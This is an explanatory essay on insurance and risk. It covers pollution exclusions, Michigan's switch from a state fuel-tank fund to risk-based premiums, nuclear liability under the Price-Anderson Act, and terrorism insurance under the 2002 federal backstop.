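Large sums still depend on whether companies could have bought pollution insurance after 1986, because of how courts divide old losses. Suppose chemicals leak steadily from 1976 to 1995 and do $20 million of damage. The owner's general liability policies covered pollution for the first ten years and excluded it for the last ten. Many courts would spread the loss evenly, at $1 million a year. If the owner could have bought separate cover after 1985 and chose not to, it must pay $10 million itself. But some states have an "unavailability" rule, under which the insurers of the first ten years must also pay for the last ten if the owner could not have bought cover.

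Brad Maurer argued in 2017 that courts had been applying this rule by mistake. He says that thousands of pages of evidence show a viable market from 1986 onwards, with insurers willing to cover both the current year and decades of earlier pollution. Maurer has worked as an underwriter and broker of environmental insurance. He is also an expert witness, and he estimates that his conclusion would save general liability insurers tens of millions of dollars.

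GAO's evidence supports part of this. AIG told GAO in 1987 that it had approved about 2,000 applicants in the previous year, but that only 400 had bought a policy. Its officials thought the rest had found the price too high or the cover too narrow. If AIG's estimates are roughly right, most of the companies it was willing to insure chose to go without.

The claim about earlier pollution is harder to accept, at least for the first years. In 1991, 70% of insured facilities had policies that excluded pollution already present when the policy began. GAO also estimated that 308 companies had received almost 1,500 refusals over the previous decade. Hazardous waste facilities are among the worst risks an insurer could be offered, and an ordinary factory may have had an easier time, so the availability of cover for earlier pollution probably varied with the site and the year. Cover was scarce and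 narrow after 1986, and some companies could not get it at any price they would consider.

Some courts have avoided the question by rejecting the rule. In 2008 a federal appeals court objected that the rule in effect gives companies insurance against a risk that insurers had decided not to take and had accepted no premium for.

Maurer's notes show policies covering more over time. Early policies excluded any contamination the owner knew about. Later ones excluded known contamination only if the owner had failed to disclose it, so an insurer had to name a disclosed problem to exclude it. This change matters to anyone who wants to buy an old factory and build on the land, because the pollution they worry about is already in the ground. Maurer cites wording from AIG, Reliance and Zurich. Zurich did not sell pollution insurance at the time of GAO's second survey, but had said it planned to start.

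Policies sold before the exclusion continued to cost insurers money. Around the beginning of 2017, thirty years after the exclusion, another insurer, The Hartford, still did not know how much it owed on its old policies. It paid $650 million for reinsurance that covered up to $1.5 billion in asbestos and pollution losses beyond the $1.7 billion it already expected to pay.

Recent exclusions for PFAS repeat much of this history. PFAS are long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick coatings, waterproof fabrics and firefighting foam. The Insurance Services Office issued a standard PFAS exclusion in 2023, and in 2024 the EPA brought two of the chemicals under the Superfund law. As in 1986, the exclusion protects insurers only on new policies, and companies can still look for cover in old ones. But the 1986 exclusion left some cover for harm from products, which the new one removes for PFAS. Insurers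 who wanted to be rid of the risk needed the new wording because PFAS are in so many products.

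## Leaking fuel tanks: a measurement of what risk-based premiums do

American petrol stations keep their fuel in buried tanks. Before 1990 nearly all of these tanks were bare steel, which rusts. Leaking fuel can reach groundwater used for drinking. GAO's *Insuring Underground Petroleum Tanks* (1988) reported about 1.4 million tanks and cited an EPA estimate that as many as 200,000 were leaking.

Under federal rules issued in 1988, a petrol station had to prove that it could pay at least $1 million for a leak, to cover the cleanup and any harm to neighbours. Few owners could buy insurance for this. The 1986 exclusion had removed pollution from ordinary policies, at least six insurers had stopped selling separate tank cover, and in late 1987 GAO could find only one company still selling much of it. Station owners protested that many would have to close, so states began setting up their own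 funds. GAO's *Owners' Ability to Comply With EPA's Financial Responsibility Requirements* (1990) counted 36 by May 1990.

A typical fund charged $100 a year for each tank and got the rest of its money from a fuel tax of about one cent a gallon. It paid for cleanups and neighbours' claims. The owner of a rusting tank beside a well paid the same fee as the owner of a new double-walled tank. The fund worked like the flat-price fund in the chemical plant example, except that motorists paid most of the cost.

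### Michigan closes its fund

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical funds in 1988 and 1989, and *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares what happened next. Indiana had set its fuel tax high enough from the start, but the other two funds ran out of money. *Retroactive Liability and Future Risk* (Boyd and Kunreuther, 1995) cites an audit which found that Michigan's fund took in just under $110 million in its first two years and spent about $250 million. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan's legislature faced public opposition to a higher tax and closed the fund to new claims. From 1 July 1995, Michigan's tank owners needed private insurance, except for a few large companies that could prove they had enough money of their own.

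Three insurers quoted these yearly premiums in 1997 for a station with three tanks. The last column shows a typical state fund's fee.

| Tanks installed | Tanks and equipment | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C | State fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Fibreglass, double-walled pipes, automatic monitoring | $1,350 | $825 | $1,320 | $300 |
| 1991 | Coated steel, rust protection, automatic monitoring | $1,500 | $1,250 | $1,320 | $300 |
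| 1985 | Bare steel, rust protection, manual monitoring | $3,500 | $1,500 | $2,563 | $300 |
| 1975 | Bare steel, no rust protection, manual monitoring | Refused | $3,800 | $5,610 | $300 |

In the insurer Zurich's 2004 price list, a new single-walled tank cost $284 a year to insure and a 25-year-old one cost $1,380. An owner with three 25-year-old tanks who replaced them this year instead of next would save almost $3,300 in premiums. Yin and colleagues estimate that doing a $100,000 project a year early costs about $2,700, mostly in interest, so the owner saves about $600 by not waiting. Under a state fund the fee stays the same, so the owner saves money by putting the work off.

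The price list also gave owners a reason to choose better replacement tanks. A double-walled tank cost about $3,000 more than a single-walled one, but the premium savings over thirty years were worth more than $5,300 at the time of purchase. A leak raised the premium on each of a station's tanks by 10% to 20%. No state fund that the economists knew of charged more after a leak.

### What happened to the leaks

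Leaks were likely to become rarer everywhere in the 1990s as owners scrapped old tanks, so a fall in Michigan would prove little by itself. Yin and colleagues compared Michigan's fall with that in the two neighbouring states, which have a similar climate and where tank owners stayed in their state funds. They used state records of about 236,000 tanks, including closed ones, and left out 1995 because the policy changed midway through the year.

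| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's annual leak rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. Across about 26,000 sites, that is about 400 fewer leaks a year, or about 3,200 over eight years. At an average cleanup cost of $125,000, the saving is about $400 million. The gap with Indiana is even larger.

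This calculation assumes that Michigan, without the change, would have cut as many leaks per 100 sites as Illinois did. But Michigan started with more leaks and older tanks, so it had more room to improve. If we assume instead that its rate would have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, to about 3.5, the policy prevented about 2,000 leaks. Using Indiana for the comparison gives about 1,600. In both cases Michigan's rate is still more than 20% below the expected rate, but the saving is closer to $200 million or $250 million.

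About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout. Their leak rate fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100 in Michigan, and from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. The number of tanks more than 20 years old per site stayed at one in Michigan but rose from 0.5 to 0.7 in Illinois. Owners in Michigan were getting rid of old tanks faster, as the premiums encouraged them to do.

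The other half came from sites that closed. The sites that closed in Michigan had leaked more often than those that closed in Illinois, and they closed sooner, though Michigan did not close a larger share of its sites. These closures can fairly count as a gain in safety, because a tank that has been removed cannot leak, but they are weaker evidence that insurance makes a continuing business more careful.

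### Could something else explain it?

Over the same period, federal law required existing tanks to have leak detection by December 1993 and rust protection by December 1998. These deadlines applied in all three states, so they cannot by themselves explain why Michigan did better. Many Illinois sites closed abruptly in 1999, after the last deadline, whereas most of Michigan's substandard sites had closed or modernised by then. Part of the effect of insurance was therefore to bring forward work that the law would soon have required anyway.

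Yin and colleagues doubt that owners with private insurance hid their leaks. The federal penalty for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day, Michigan and Illinois each inspected 30% to 40% of tanks every year, and inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank. Anyone buying the site would normally test it too. EPA officials knew of no difference in reporting between owners in state funds and owners with private insurance.

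The economists also argue that reporting an insured leak costs an owner little, but this is less convincing for a leak that began before the policy did. EPA (2011) examined 25 tank policies from 12 insurers and found that all were claims-made, so an owner who finds a leak from before the policy's retroactive date usually has to pay for it. Michigan's fund would have paid for such a leak, so tank owners there had a stronger reason to look for old leaks while the fund was open.

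The timing of discoveries could also distort the comparison, because a leak enters the records when somebody finds it. North Carolina DEQ, the state's environmental agency, noted that owners often discover leaks when they upgrade their tanks. In 1992 Michigan's fund announced that it would stop taking claims after 90 days, although the legislature then rescued it. If owners hurried to find old leaks while the public would still pay, Michigan's rate would look too high before 1995 and too low afterwards. A single rush cannot explain the whole result, because Michigan's rate was above Illinois's in every year up to 1995 and below it in most years after that. The change in the age of the tanks also does not depend on when anyone found a leak.

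Michigan also changed its cleanup law in 1995. The state's Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board, in *The Report* (2013), describes a move from strict liability to liability based on who caused the leak, and from uniform cleanup standards to ones based on the risk at each site. Cheaper cleanups under the new standards should, if anything, have made owners more willing to report leaks. But the new liability rule may have changed who had to report, and Yin and colleagues do not separate its effect from that of insurance.

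The study covers thousands of sites, but only one of its states, Michigan, changed its policy. The small margins of error in its tables account for mistakes in the records, but not for the possibility that something else happened only in Michigan. Nine more states closed their funds to new claims between 1996 and 2007, and Yin and colleagues called for repeating the test there. Until someone does, it is reasonable to believe that the switch reduced leaks, but the size of the reduction is less certain.

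### Two kinds of cover

The study compares owners in a flat-price fund with owners who pay a risk-based premium, which are two rows of the chemical plant table. Federal law required all owners to prove they could pay for a leak, so the study has no group of uninsured stations and cannot show whether insurance made stations safer than they would have been without it. Without insurance, a solvent oil company that understood the danger might have replaced its tanks just as quickly, while a small station might have done nothing, since one bad leak could cost more than the business was worth.

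It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the premiums. After 1995, Michigan had 5.78 leaks a year for every 100 sites still open. At $125,000 per leak, that is about $7,200 a year per site, more than any of the 1997 quotations. Insurers who charged less than that were presumably not paying for all of the leaks, many of which may have been old ones that their policies excluded. Michigan owners therefore faced risk-based premiums and also bore more of the loss themselves than Illinois owners did. Either would encourage them to replace a rusty tank. Measuring the effect of the premiums alone would require a state that raised its fund's fee for old tanks and left the cover unchanged.

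### Why insurers sold this cover

In the late 1980s most insurers regarded tank leaks as unpredictable, but the two companies that had been selling most of the cover told GAO why they had been willing to insure them. There were many tanks of modest size, and claims were frequent but small, averaging less than $30,000 at one company and $80,000 to $100,000 at the other. The only pollutant was petroleum, which people can smell or taste even in tiny amounts. Only the tank's owner or operator was liable, so an insurer did not have to worry about the finances of dozens of other parties, as it did at a Superfund dump.

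GAO thought more insurers would offer coverage once the tanks improved, and compared them with oil tankers and other ships. Nearly 90% of the ship owners who had to prove they could pay for an oil spill could get affordable insurance. The government monitored ships closely, crews usually noticed spills at once, and the law generally limited an owner's liability.

The 1988 rules gave tanks some of the same advantages, though not the limit on liability. New tanks had to resist rust and have leak detection, and owners had to upgrade older tanks to match. Insurers could also learn a good deal about a tank from its age and material, which the owner could report on a form, whereas a landfill needed an engineering survey.

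The legal duty to have cover created demand for it. The EPA imposed this duty on tank owners without waiting for the market to grow, although it had waited with factories. By early 1990, GAO could identify 11 insurers offering full cover to smaller owners. The market was still fragile. Three of these companies had sold more than 90% of the roughly 3,400 policies, and one of them went into liquidation that May. A Texas official said the only company offering cover to the smallest owners there charged $45,000.

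State funds helped these owners but took customers from insurers. Federated, the largest seller, announced in February 1990 that it would stop insuring owners in 14 states that had funds. Boyd and Kunreuther explain that private insurers had no reason to enter most states because they could not match the funds' subsidised price. When Michigan closed its fund, owners who had never needed an insurer had to find one.

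A duty to insure is also fairly easy to enforce. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, compare it with two alternatives, fines and inspections. Fines after a leak do not deter a small firm that can avoid paying by going bankrupt. Regulators cannot afford to check that every firm maintains its tanks, but checking that a firm has insurance takes much less work.

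### Who should pay for old leaks?

Private insurance deals badly with a tank that is already leaking, because the loss is no longer a matter of chance. Boyd and Kunreuther show that making the owner pay for such a leak can make future leaks more likely, even though it seems fair.

Suppose a station is worth $120,000 on a clean site. New tanks would cost $20,000 and reduce the chance of a leak from 30% to 5%. A leak would cost $150,000, which would bankrupt the owner, so the owner stands to lose only the $120,000. Cutting the chance of that loss by 25 percentage points is worth $30,000 to the owner, which is more than the tanks cost, so the owner buys them.

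Now suppose there is already a leak, and dealing with it would cost $110,000. With the new tanks the total is $130,000, more than the station is worth. The owner can lose no more than $120,000 by doing nothing, so the old tanks stay in the ground and the leak spreads. In the economists' model, an owner with an old leak acts only if

*value of the business > cost of the old leak + cost of new tanks.*

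If the public pays for the old leak, the station is worth $120,000 to its owner again, and buying new tanks makes sense. But if the fund also promises to pay 90% of the cost of future leaks, a leak would cost the owner only $15,000. The benefit of new tanks to the owner then falls from $30,000 to $3,750, and the owner keeps the old ones. Boyd and Kunreuther therefore recommend public money for leaks that began before a fixed date and private insurance for later ones.

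A fund could also cover future leaks without doing this damage if it refused to pay owners who had not upgraded, and if owners expected it to refuse. An EPA official told Yin and colleagues that states with the power to refuse did not necessarily use it. Owners and legislators regarded payment as an entitlement, and refusing it could leave the pollution in the ground. An insurer has less reason to pay such owners anyway. Separating old leaks from new ones is also harder in practice than in the model, because a tank can leak for years before anyone notices, and its owner may be unable to prove when the leak began.

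Michigan came close to this recommendation when it closed its fund and borrowed money to pay the claims that owners had already filed, but it did not keep the arrangement. In 2013 the Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board concluded that private insurance was not the best way to provide predictable, reliable protection for health and the environment, and recommended a state fund. Six of its nine members came from fuel companies or their trade associations, which had an interest in cheaper cover, but the board also relied on evidence from the EPA's study of gaps in tank policies. An insurer that can refuse to pay gives owners a reason to be careful, but a refusal may also delay a cleanup.

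Michigan's new fund covers leaks found since 30 December 2014 and pays up to $1 million a claim, according to the State of Michigan's *Submitting an MUSTA cleanup fund claim*. The deductible is $2,000 for an owner with seven tanks or fewer and $10,000 for one with more. The deductible does not depend on the tanks' age or material.

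## Nuclear power: cover created by a pool, a mandate and a liability cap

Insurers could price fuel tanks because there were more than a million of them and most leaks cost little. By contrast, when American utilities began planning commercial reactors in the 1950s, insurers had no accident records to work from, and premiums from a handful of plants would never pay for a disaster.

No one knew how large a disaster might be, either. Congress asked for a study, and in 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, polled experts and put the chance at about one in a million a year for each reactor. It admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

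American insurers pooled their money and offered $60 million of liability cover, less than 1% of the damage in Brookhaven's worst case. Trout writes that utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. An accident could have cost a utility everything it owned, including its coal plants.

### The Price-Anderson Act

In September 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required owners of large reactors to buy liability insurance. The act promised $500 million of federal money on top of the insurers' $60 million and barred victims from suing for more than the combined $560 million. That limit was 8% of Brookhaven's worst-case damage estimate. Wood (1981), in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, says that Congress chose an amount it could pay without disturbing the federal budget.

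These terms suited the insurers. Every owner had to buy cover, so the pool did not risk attracting only the dangerous plants, and no claim could exceed a sum agreed in advance. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says that insurers have sold this cover for more than 60 years without the fluctuations that affect nearly all other kinds of insurance.

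The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says that all other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because the Act already provides for the claims. A family living beside a reactor cannot insure its house against radiation and must claim on the reactor's cover. The exclusion also prevents one accident from triggering the reactor's policy and thousands of home policies together, so insurers can work out the most they could lose. The law made sure that nuclear victims had replacement cover, up to the limit, whereas factory owners who lost pollution cover in 1986 had to search for their own.

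In 1975 Congress began to replace the federal money with money from the industry. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every owner of a large reactor must help pay, wherever the accident happened. By November 1982 there were 80 such reactors, and the private money exceeded the old $560 million liability limit. That ended the federal promise to pay for accidents at large reactors, and the limit has since risen with the private money. The table uses the NRC's July 2025 figures to show who would pay for harm to the public.

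| Part of the damage | Who pays | Most they pay |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | The insurers' pool | $500 million for each site |
| Next $15 billion | Owners of all 95 participating reactors | $158 million for each reactor |
| Next $0.75 billion | The same owners, if a court finds that claims may exceed the first two layers | $7.9 million for each reactor |
| The rest | Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | No set amount |

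The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total at about $16.3 billion, which changes as reactors join or leave. The Act now runs until the end of 2065.

If an accident does $2 billion of damage, the pool pays $500 million and the owners divide the other $1.5 billion equally, at about $15.8 million per reactor. The owner of the best-run reactor pays the same as the owner of the one that failed. About 97% of the available money comes from this arrangement, which is much like the flat-price fund in the chemical plant example. A company with one reactor bears only about 1% of any damage above $500 million that its own carelessness causes.

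Nobody has set this money aside, so owners would have to find it after an accident, when regulators might have shut other reactors of the same design. Reitze and Rowe (1987) argued that the Act was badly underfunded for a serious accident and that deferring the premiums did not allocate the risk fairly.

### Inspectors and rival owners

The premium depends on the plant only for the first $500 million of cover. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells this cover, charged an average of about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor. Its engineers inspect each site, share their findings and recommendations with the owner, and calculate an engineering rating that can add a surcharge to the basic premium.

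Citing research published by J. E. Gudgel in 2022, Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the NRC's own reports on plants and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's safety institute. Trout does not say how strong the correlation is. The correlation with the INPO index is more interesting because INPO usually keeps the index private, so the insurers' engineers could not simply have copied it.

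Even an accurate rating can change the premium too little to affect what an owner does. A 20% surcharge on the average premium would be $220,000 a year, a trivial amount for a power station. In 1981, the premium depended mainly on the reactor's size and on the people and property around it, which an owner can hardly change once the plant is running. The engineers' recommendations may therefore matter more than the surcharge.

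Owners insure their own plants separately from their liability to others, and the sums are larger than the liability claims have been. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and its core was badly damaged. The cleanup took about 12 years and cost about $973 million, according to Arceneaux and colleagues, while the liability insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The NRC afterwards required every site to carry insurance, now at least $1.06 billion, for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged reactor. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company owned by its customers, provides this insurance.

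NEIL is a mutual, so its members pay for one another's accidents and each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. It requires them to belong to INPO, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), which proposes a similar scheme for AI developers, describes a utility that ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the warnings to the utility's board and to the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs, which an insurance surcharge would have been very unlikely to bring about.

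Reactors did become safer. Taylor (1992), in *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, a memo from the head of the NRC's staff, says that the risk from equipment failures and operating errors that could have led to core damage had fallen greatly since the 1970s. Emergency shutdowns also became rarer, falling to an average of about 1.6 per reactor in 1990, close to the industry's goal of 1.5. Taylor credits much of the improvement to rules the NRC made after Three Mile Island. One set of changes made the backup system for supplying cooling water between five and a hundred times as reliable. Taylor also credits INPO's inspections, but says that nobody can measure how much the NRC, INPO and individual utilities each contributed. The memo does not mention insurance premiums as a cause.

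### What the premiums implied about accidents

Some writers make the bolder claim that nuclear insurance premiums were a better guide to the danger than the estimates of the government's experts. The official *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, worked backwards from premiums and found that insurers seemed to expect a serious accident about once every 400 reactor-years.

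They were designing a fund to pay for dismantling reactors after accidents, and needed to know how often it would have to pay. If an insurer roughly breaks even, its premium reveals the chance of a major accident:

*P = R × F × (1 − N) ÷ (S × A)*

P is the yearly chance of a major accident at one reactor, and R is the premium. N is the share of the premium that goes on expenses, so 1 − N is the share left for claims. F is the share of claims that comes from major accidents, and S is what such an accident costs the insurer. A adjusts for investment income, refunds and similar features.

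| | Liability insurance | Insurance of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly premium (R) | $273,000 to $380,000 | $1 million to $1.75 million |
| Share left for claims (1 − N) | 70% | 70% |
| Share of claims from major accidents (F) | 99% | 75% |
| Insurer's cost of a major accident (S) | $73 million to $93 million | $300 million |
| Adjustment (A) | 0.79 to 1.16 | 0.94 to 1.09 |
| Implied chance (P) | 1 in 571 to 1 in 219 | 1 in 622 to 1 in 307 |

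Chernick and colleagues settled on an estimate of about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 750 and 1 in 200. They also tried using the premiums of two mutuals, but these can bill their members after an accident, so an ordinary year's premium is much less informative. One mutual's premiums gave a range from 1 in 277 to 1 in 2,173.

The 1 in 400 figure is hard to treat as a forecast because insurers set the 1981 premiums after Three Mile Island. By then, ordinary American commercial reactors had run for 517 reactor-years with one such accident, so dividing one by 517 would have given a rate close to the insurers' figure. The economists also used the costs of Three Mile Island to choose some of the numbers in the formula.

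Better evidence comes from a similar calculation that Herbert Denenberg, a Pennsylvania insurance commissioner, made in 1973 for a licensing hearing about Three Mile Island itself. Wood describes the results. Insurers charged $32,500 a year for the first $1 million of liability cover on a typical reactor, and the price fell in steps to $1,000 for each million between $40 million and the $95 million maximum. If 58% of the premium went on claims, the $1,000 price implied about a 1 in 1,700 chance per year of an accident that large.

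The 1979 accident led to a $25 million settlement. In the 1973 price list, cover at that level cost $1,625 per million, which implies a chance of about 1 in 1,060 per reactor-year. The official *Reactor Safety Study* implied 1 in 33,000 for an accident that costly. Wood calculates that the chance of such an accident within 500 reactor-years was only 1.5% on the official figure, but nearly 40% on the insurers' figure. One accident cannot establish a rate, but this one makes the official figure hard to believe for the reactors of the 1970s.

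If insurers had believed the official figure of 1 in 20,000, profit and caution would have had to account for about 97% of the average liability premium. Chernick and colleagues calculate that this chance of a core melt would have justified a premium of about $12,700, even if every melt cost the insurers their full limit of $160 million. The actual average was $380,000. Assumed severity cannot explain the difference either, because the policy limit caps the insurers' loss at $160 million, and using that figure only halves the chance of a melt implied by the premiums.

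Caution still explains a good deal of the price. The pools' general manager said that no insurer would tie up its money for less than $1,000 for each million of cover. An insurer that put the yearly chance of losing that million at 1 in 20,000 would expect to pay only $50 a year in claims, but would still charge $1,000. The price of the top layer is therefore weak evidence of what insurers thought about the largest accidents. Subtracting $1,000 from the $1,625 price as a charge for tying up money leaves an implied chance of about 1 in 2,800, still twelve times the official figure. Wood adds that pool members had room to collude on price, though he saw no sign that the pool stopped them from offering more cover.

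The figures behind the 50-fold gap also cover different events. The official one is for core melts, whereas insurers pay for any accident that damages a plant or leads to claims from neighbours. The *Reactor Safety Study* assumed that accidents causing major damage to the plant were much more common than the ones it examined, so the 1 in 400 derived from plant insurance need not contradict it. The liability premiums are harder to reconcile with the study, which predicted that most core melts would do less than $1 million of damage to other people's property.

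Trout says that insurers put the rate of core damage at 1 in 400 and, citing Taylor's memo, that later accident data proved this estimate more accurate. But Taylor calls the absolute level of risk very uncertain and does not compare it with the insurers' figure. A study that the NRC (1982) circulated supports Trout better. It used Three Mile Island and two near misses to estimate that the rate of severe core damage in the 1970s was between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220. According to the NRC (1983), INPO replied that this was 30 times too high, partly because INPO allowed for repairs that owners had made since the accident.

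Experience after 1981 favours the lower estimates. American reactors have since run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 400 reactor-years, there should have been about ten further serious accidents, but there has been none on the scale of Three Mile Island. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate a 5% chance of core damage over ten years. If that covers all 94 reactors operating when they wrote, the rate is about 1 in 19,000 reactor-years, close to the 1975 estimate.

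Premiums have hardly reflected this improvement. Liability insurance cost about $2,600 per million dollars of cover in 1973, $2,400 in 1981 and $2,200 in 2025. Owners pay less than these prices suggest, because the pool has long refunded, after ten years, any money it did not need for claims. Even so, the price barely moved after the worst accident in the industry's history, or during four decades without another. Premiums were a useful warning in the 1970s that the official estimate was too low, but they have been a poor guide to whether reactors were becoming safer.

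### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

Critics call the limit on liability an unjustified subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of a major accident (Congressional Research Service, 2018). The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan did more than $200 billion of damage. Under the American limit, victims or taxpayers would bear about $184 billion of that.

The size of the subsidy depends on the accident rate. Suppose, for illustration, that one core-damage accident in ten is as bad as Fukushima. If core-damage accidents happen once in 19,000 reactor-years, the expected damage above the limit is about $1 million a year for each reactor, roughly what the owner of a single reactor pays for liability insurance. If they happen once in 400 reactor-years, it is about $46 million. Only the larger figure would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to build a reactor.

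Arceneaux and colleagues say that the Act has met its aims at negligible cost to the public. That is true of the money spent so far, but taxpayers still carry some of the risk. Although the federal payment for large reactors has ended, Congress has committed itself to consider further relief if claims exceed the limit, and that relief could be expensive.

Supporters reply that without the Act victims might receive less money, and later. At Three Mile Island, insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they did not use, and families returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also paid lost wages to more than 600 people and families, although the last lawsuits continued until 2003.

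Abolishing the limit would not make owners pay for all the damage, because many would lack the assets to cover the worst accidents. Wood makes this point, although he thought the $560 million limit was too low after two decades of inflation. A small utility with unlimited liability might leave its victims with much less than $16.3 billion.

But this reply leaves out how the owners share the bill. After an accident, a company with one reactor owes at most about $166 million towards the public's losses, however large they are, and many such companies could pay far more. Sharing the cost among all owners may therefore weaken each owner's incentive to be careful more than the overall limit does.

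Wood doubts Congress's 1957 assumption that owners' liability had little effect on safety. The best argument for the assumption is that an owner already stands to lose a great deal at the plant itself in an accident. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost nearly fourteen times what the insurers paid in claims and legal costs, and the owner also lost a reactor. Insurance now covers much of such a loss, but an owner still has good reason to prevent a meltdown. It has much less reason to pay for precautions that help only the neighbours once the reactor is beyond saving, such as a stronger containment building or a site farther from a city.

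## Terrorism after 2001: exclusions and the government backstop

Congress arranged nuclear insurance before any commercial American reactor had had a serious accident. It acted on terrorism insurance only after the 2001 attacks. Insurers had to cover losses from those attacks under policies whose premiums had included nothing for terrorism.

Before September 2001, a standard American business policy covered terrorism, according to *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (Hemenway, 2026). Most of this was silent cover, because insurers had generally not thought to exclude terrorism, and they did not charge separately for it.

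The attacks of 11 September cost insurers about $32.5 billion. The US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office, which helps run the programme described below, puts that at roughly $59 billion in 2024 dollars in its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insurers had to pay on many kinds of policy at once. Owners claimed for their buildings, businesses claimed for lost income, and employers' insurers paid for dead and injured workers. Liability claims made up about 12% of the total. An insurer that had carefully limited the cover it sold on each building could still find that it had insured a tower, several of its tenants and their staff.

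Reinsurers paid about two-thirds of the insured losses and then began to exclude terrorism. They can change their terms at renewal without a regulator's approval, but state regulators usually have to approve the wording of ordinary business policies. Insurers therefore faced carrying the whole risk themselves until the states let them exclude it too, which most did in early 2002. *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, a press release from Senator Mike Crapo, a sponsor of the current renewal bill, says that this left businesses without access to cover.

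Some buyers could still get cover, but less of it and at a much higher price. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. After the attacks, insurers offered it only $150 million, for $6.9 million a year. The price of each $1 million of cover had risen from about $167 to $46,000, or 276-fold. If the whole premium had gone to claims, it would have paid for a $150 million attack on the airport every 22 years. Insurers probably didn't expect attacks that often. They had just lost a great deal of capital and had no idea of the odds, and either would push up the price.

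State laws forbid insurers from excluding terrorism, even nuclear or biological attacks, from workers' compensation, the policies that pay employees injured at work. These policies also have no overall limit on payouts. An insurer worried about 5,000 employees in one tower could only charge more or turn the employer away. After the 2001 attacks, more employers ended up in the "residual market", where states make insurers share the customers that none of them wants, usually at higher premiums.

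### Did the missing cover delay building?

A bank that lends $300 million against an office tower wants the tower insured, because the loan loses its security if the building is destroyed. If the owner's policy excludes terrorism, the bank may refuse the loan or demand separate cover that no insurer sells. Congress cited this problem when it acted in 2002, finding that the shortage of terrorism insurance "could seriously hamper" construction and property sales, raise rents and suppress economic activity.

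That was a forecast, and so was much of the later testimony. Crapo's press release says the gap "threatened" broad damage. The Federal Insurance Office repeats the finding from 2002 but gives no count of projects that stopped for lack of cover. The country was also in a recession in 2001, which would have delayed some building anyway.

Businesses' decisions once cover returned are more informative. In 2003, the first full year in which insurers had to offer terrorism cover, only 27% of policies included it. If the lack of cover had been holding up business everywhere, we would expect far more buyers to have taken it. But most policies belong to small firms, so the 27% figure is little guide to a few hundred very large buildings whose lenders had strict insurance requirements. The shortage probably delayed some big projects in city centres, but the evidence that it held back the wider economy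 is weak.

### How the 2002 Act works

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002 as a three-year measure and has extended it four times. The act created a government backstop, a promise to pay part of the losses above a certain level. The rules below apply in 2026.

The Act requires insurers that sell the listed kinds of business policies to offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as the rest of the policy. It does not limit the price, though state law may, and the customer can decline the cover. If a policy excludes radiation whatever its cause, the insurer may also exclude radiation from a terrorist's bomb.

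After an attack, the Treasury Secretary decides whether to certify it as an act of terrorism. The attack must have been violent or dangerous, been intended to coerce the American public or government, and caused at least $5 million in insurance losses. The Secretary cannot certify an act committed as part of a war declared by Congress, except for workers' compensation coverage.

Each insurer then pays its own deductible, which is 20% of the premiums it earned in the previous year on all the listed kinds of policy. (This deductible is separate from the one in a customer's policy.) The Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that, and the insurer pays the other 20%. The Treasury pays only if the whole industry's losses for the year exceed a trigger of $200 million.

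Suppose a bomb causes $1.2 billion of insured damage, split equally among three insurers. One is very large, one is medium-sized, and one is a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures.

| | Large insurer | Medium insurer | Captive insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's listed premiums | $10 billion | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Deductible (20% of premiums) | $2 billion | $200 million | $2 million |
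| Loss from the attack | $400 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| Loss above the deductible | None | $200 million | $398 million |
| Treasury pays (80% of that) | Nothing | $160 million | $318.4 million |
| Insurer pays | $400 million | $240 million | $81.6 million |

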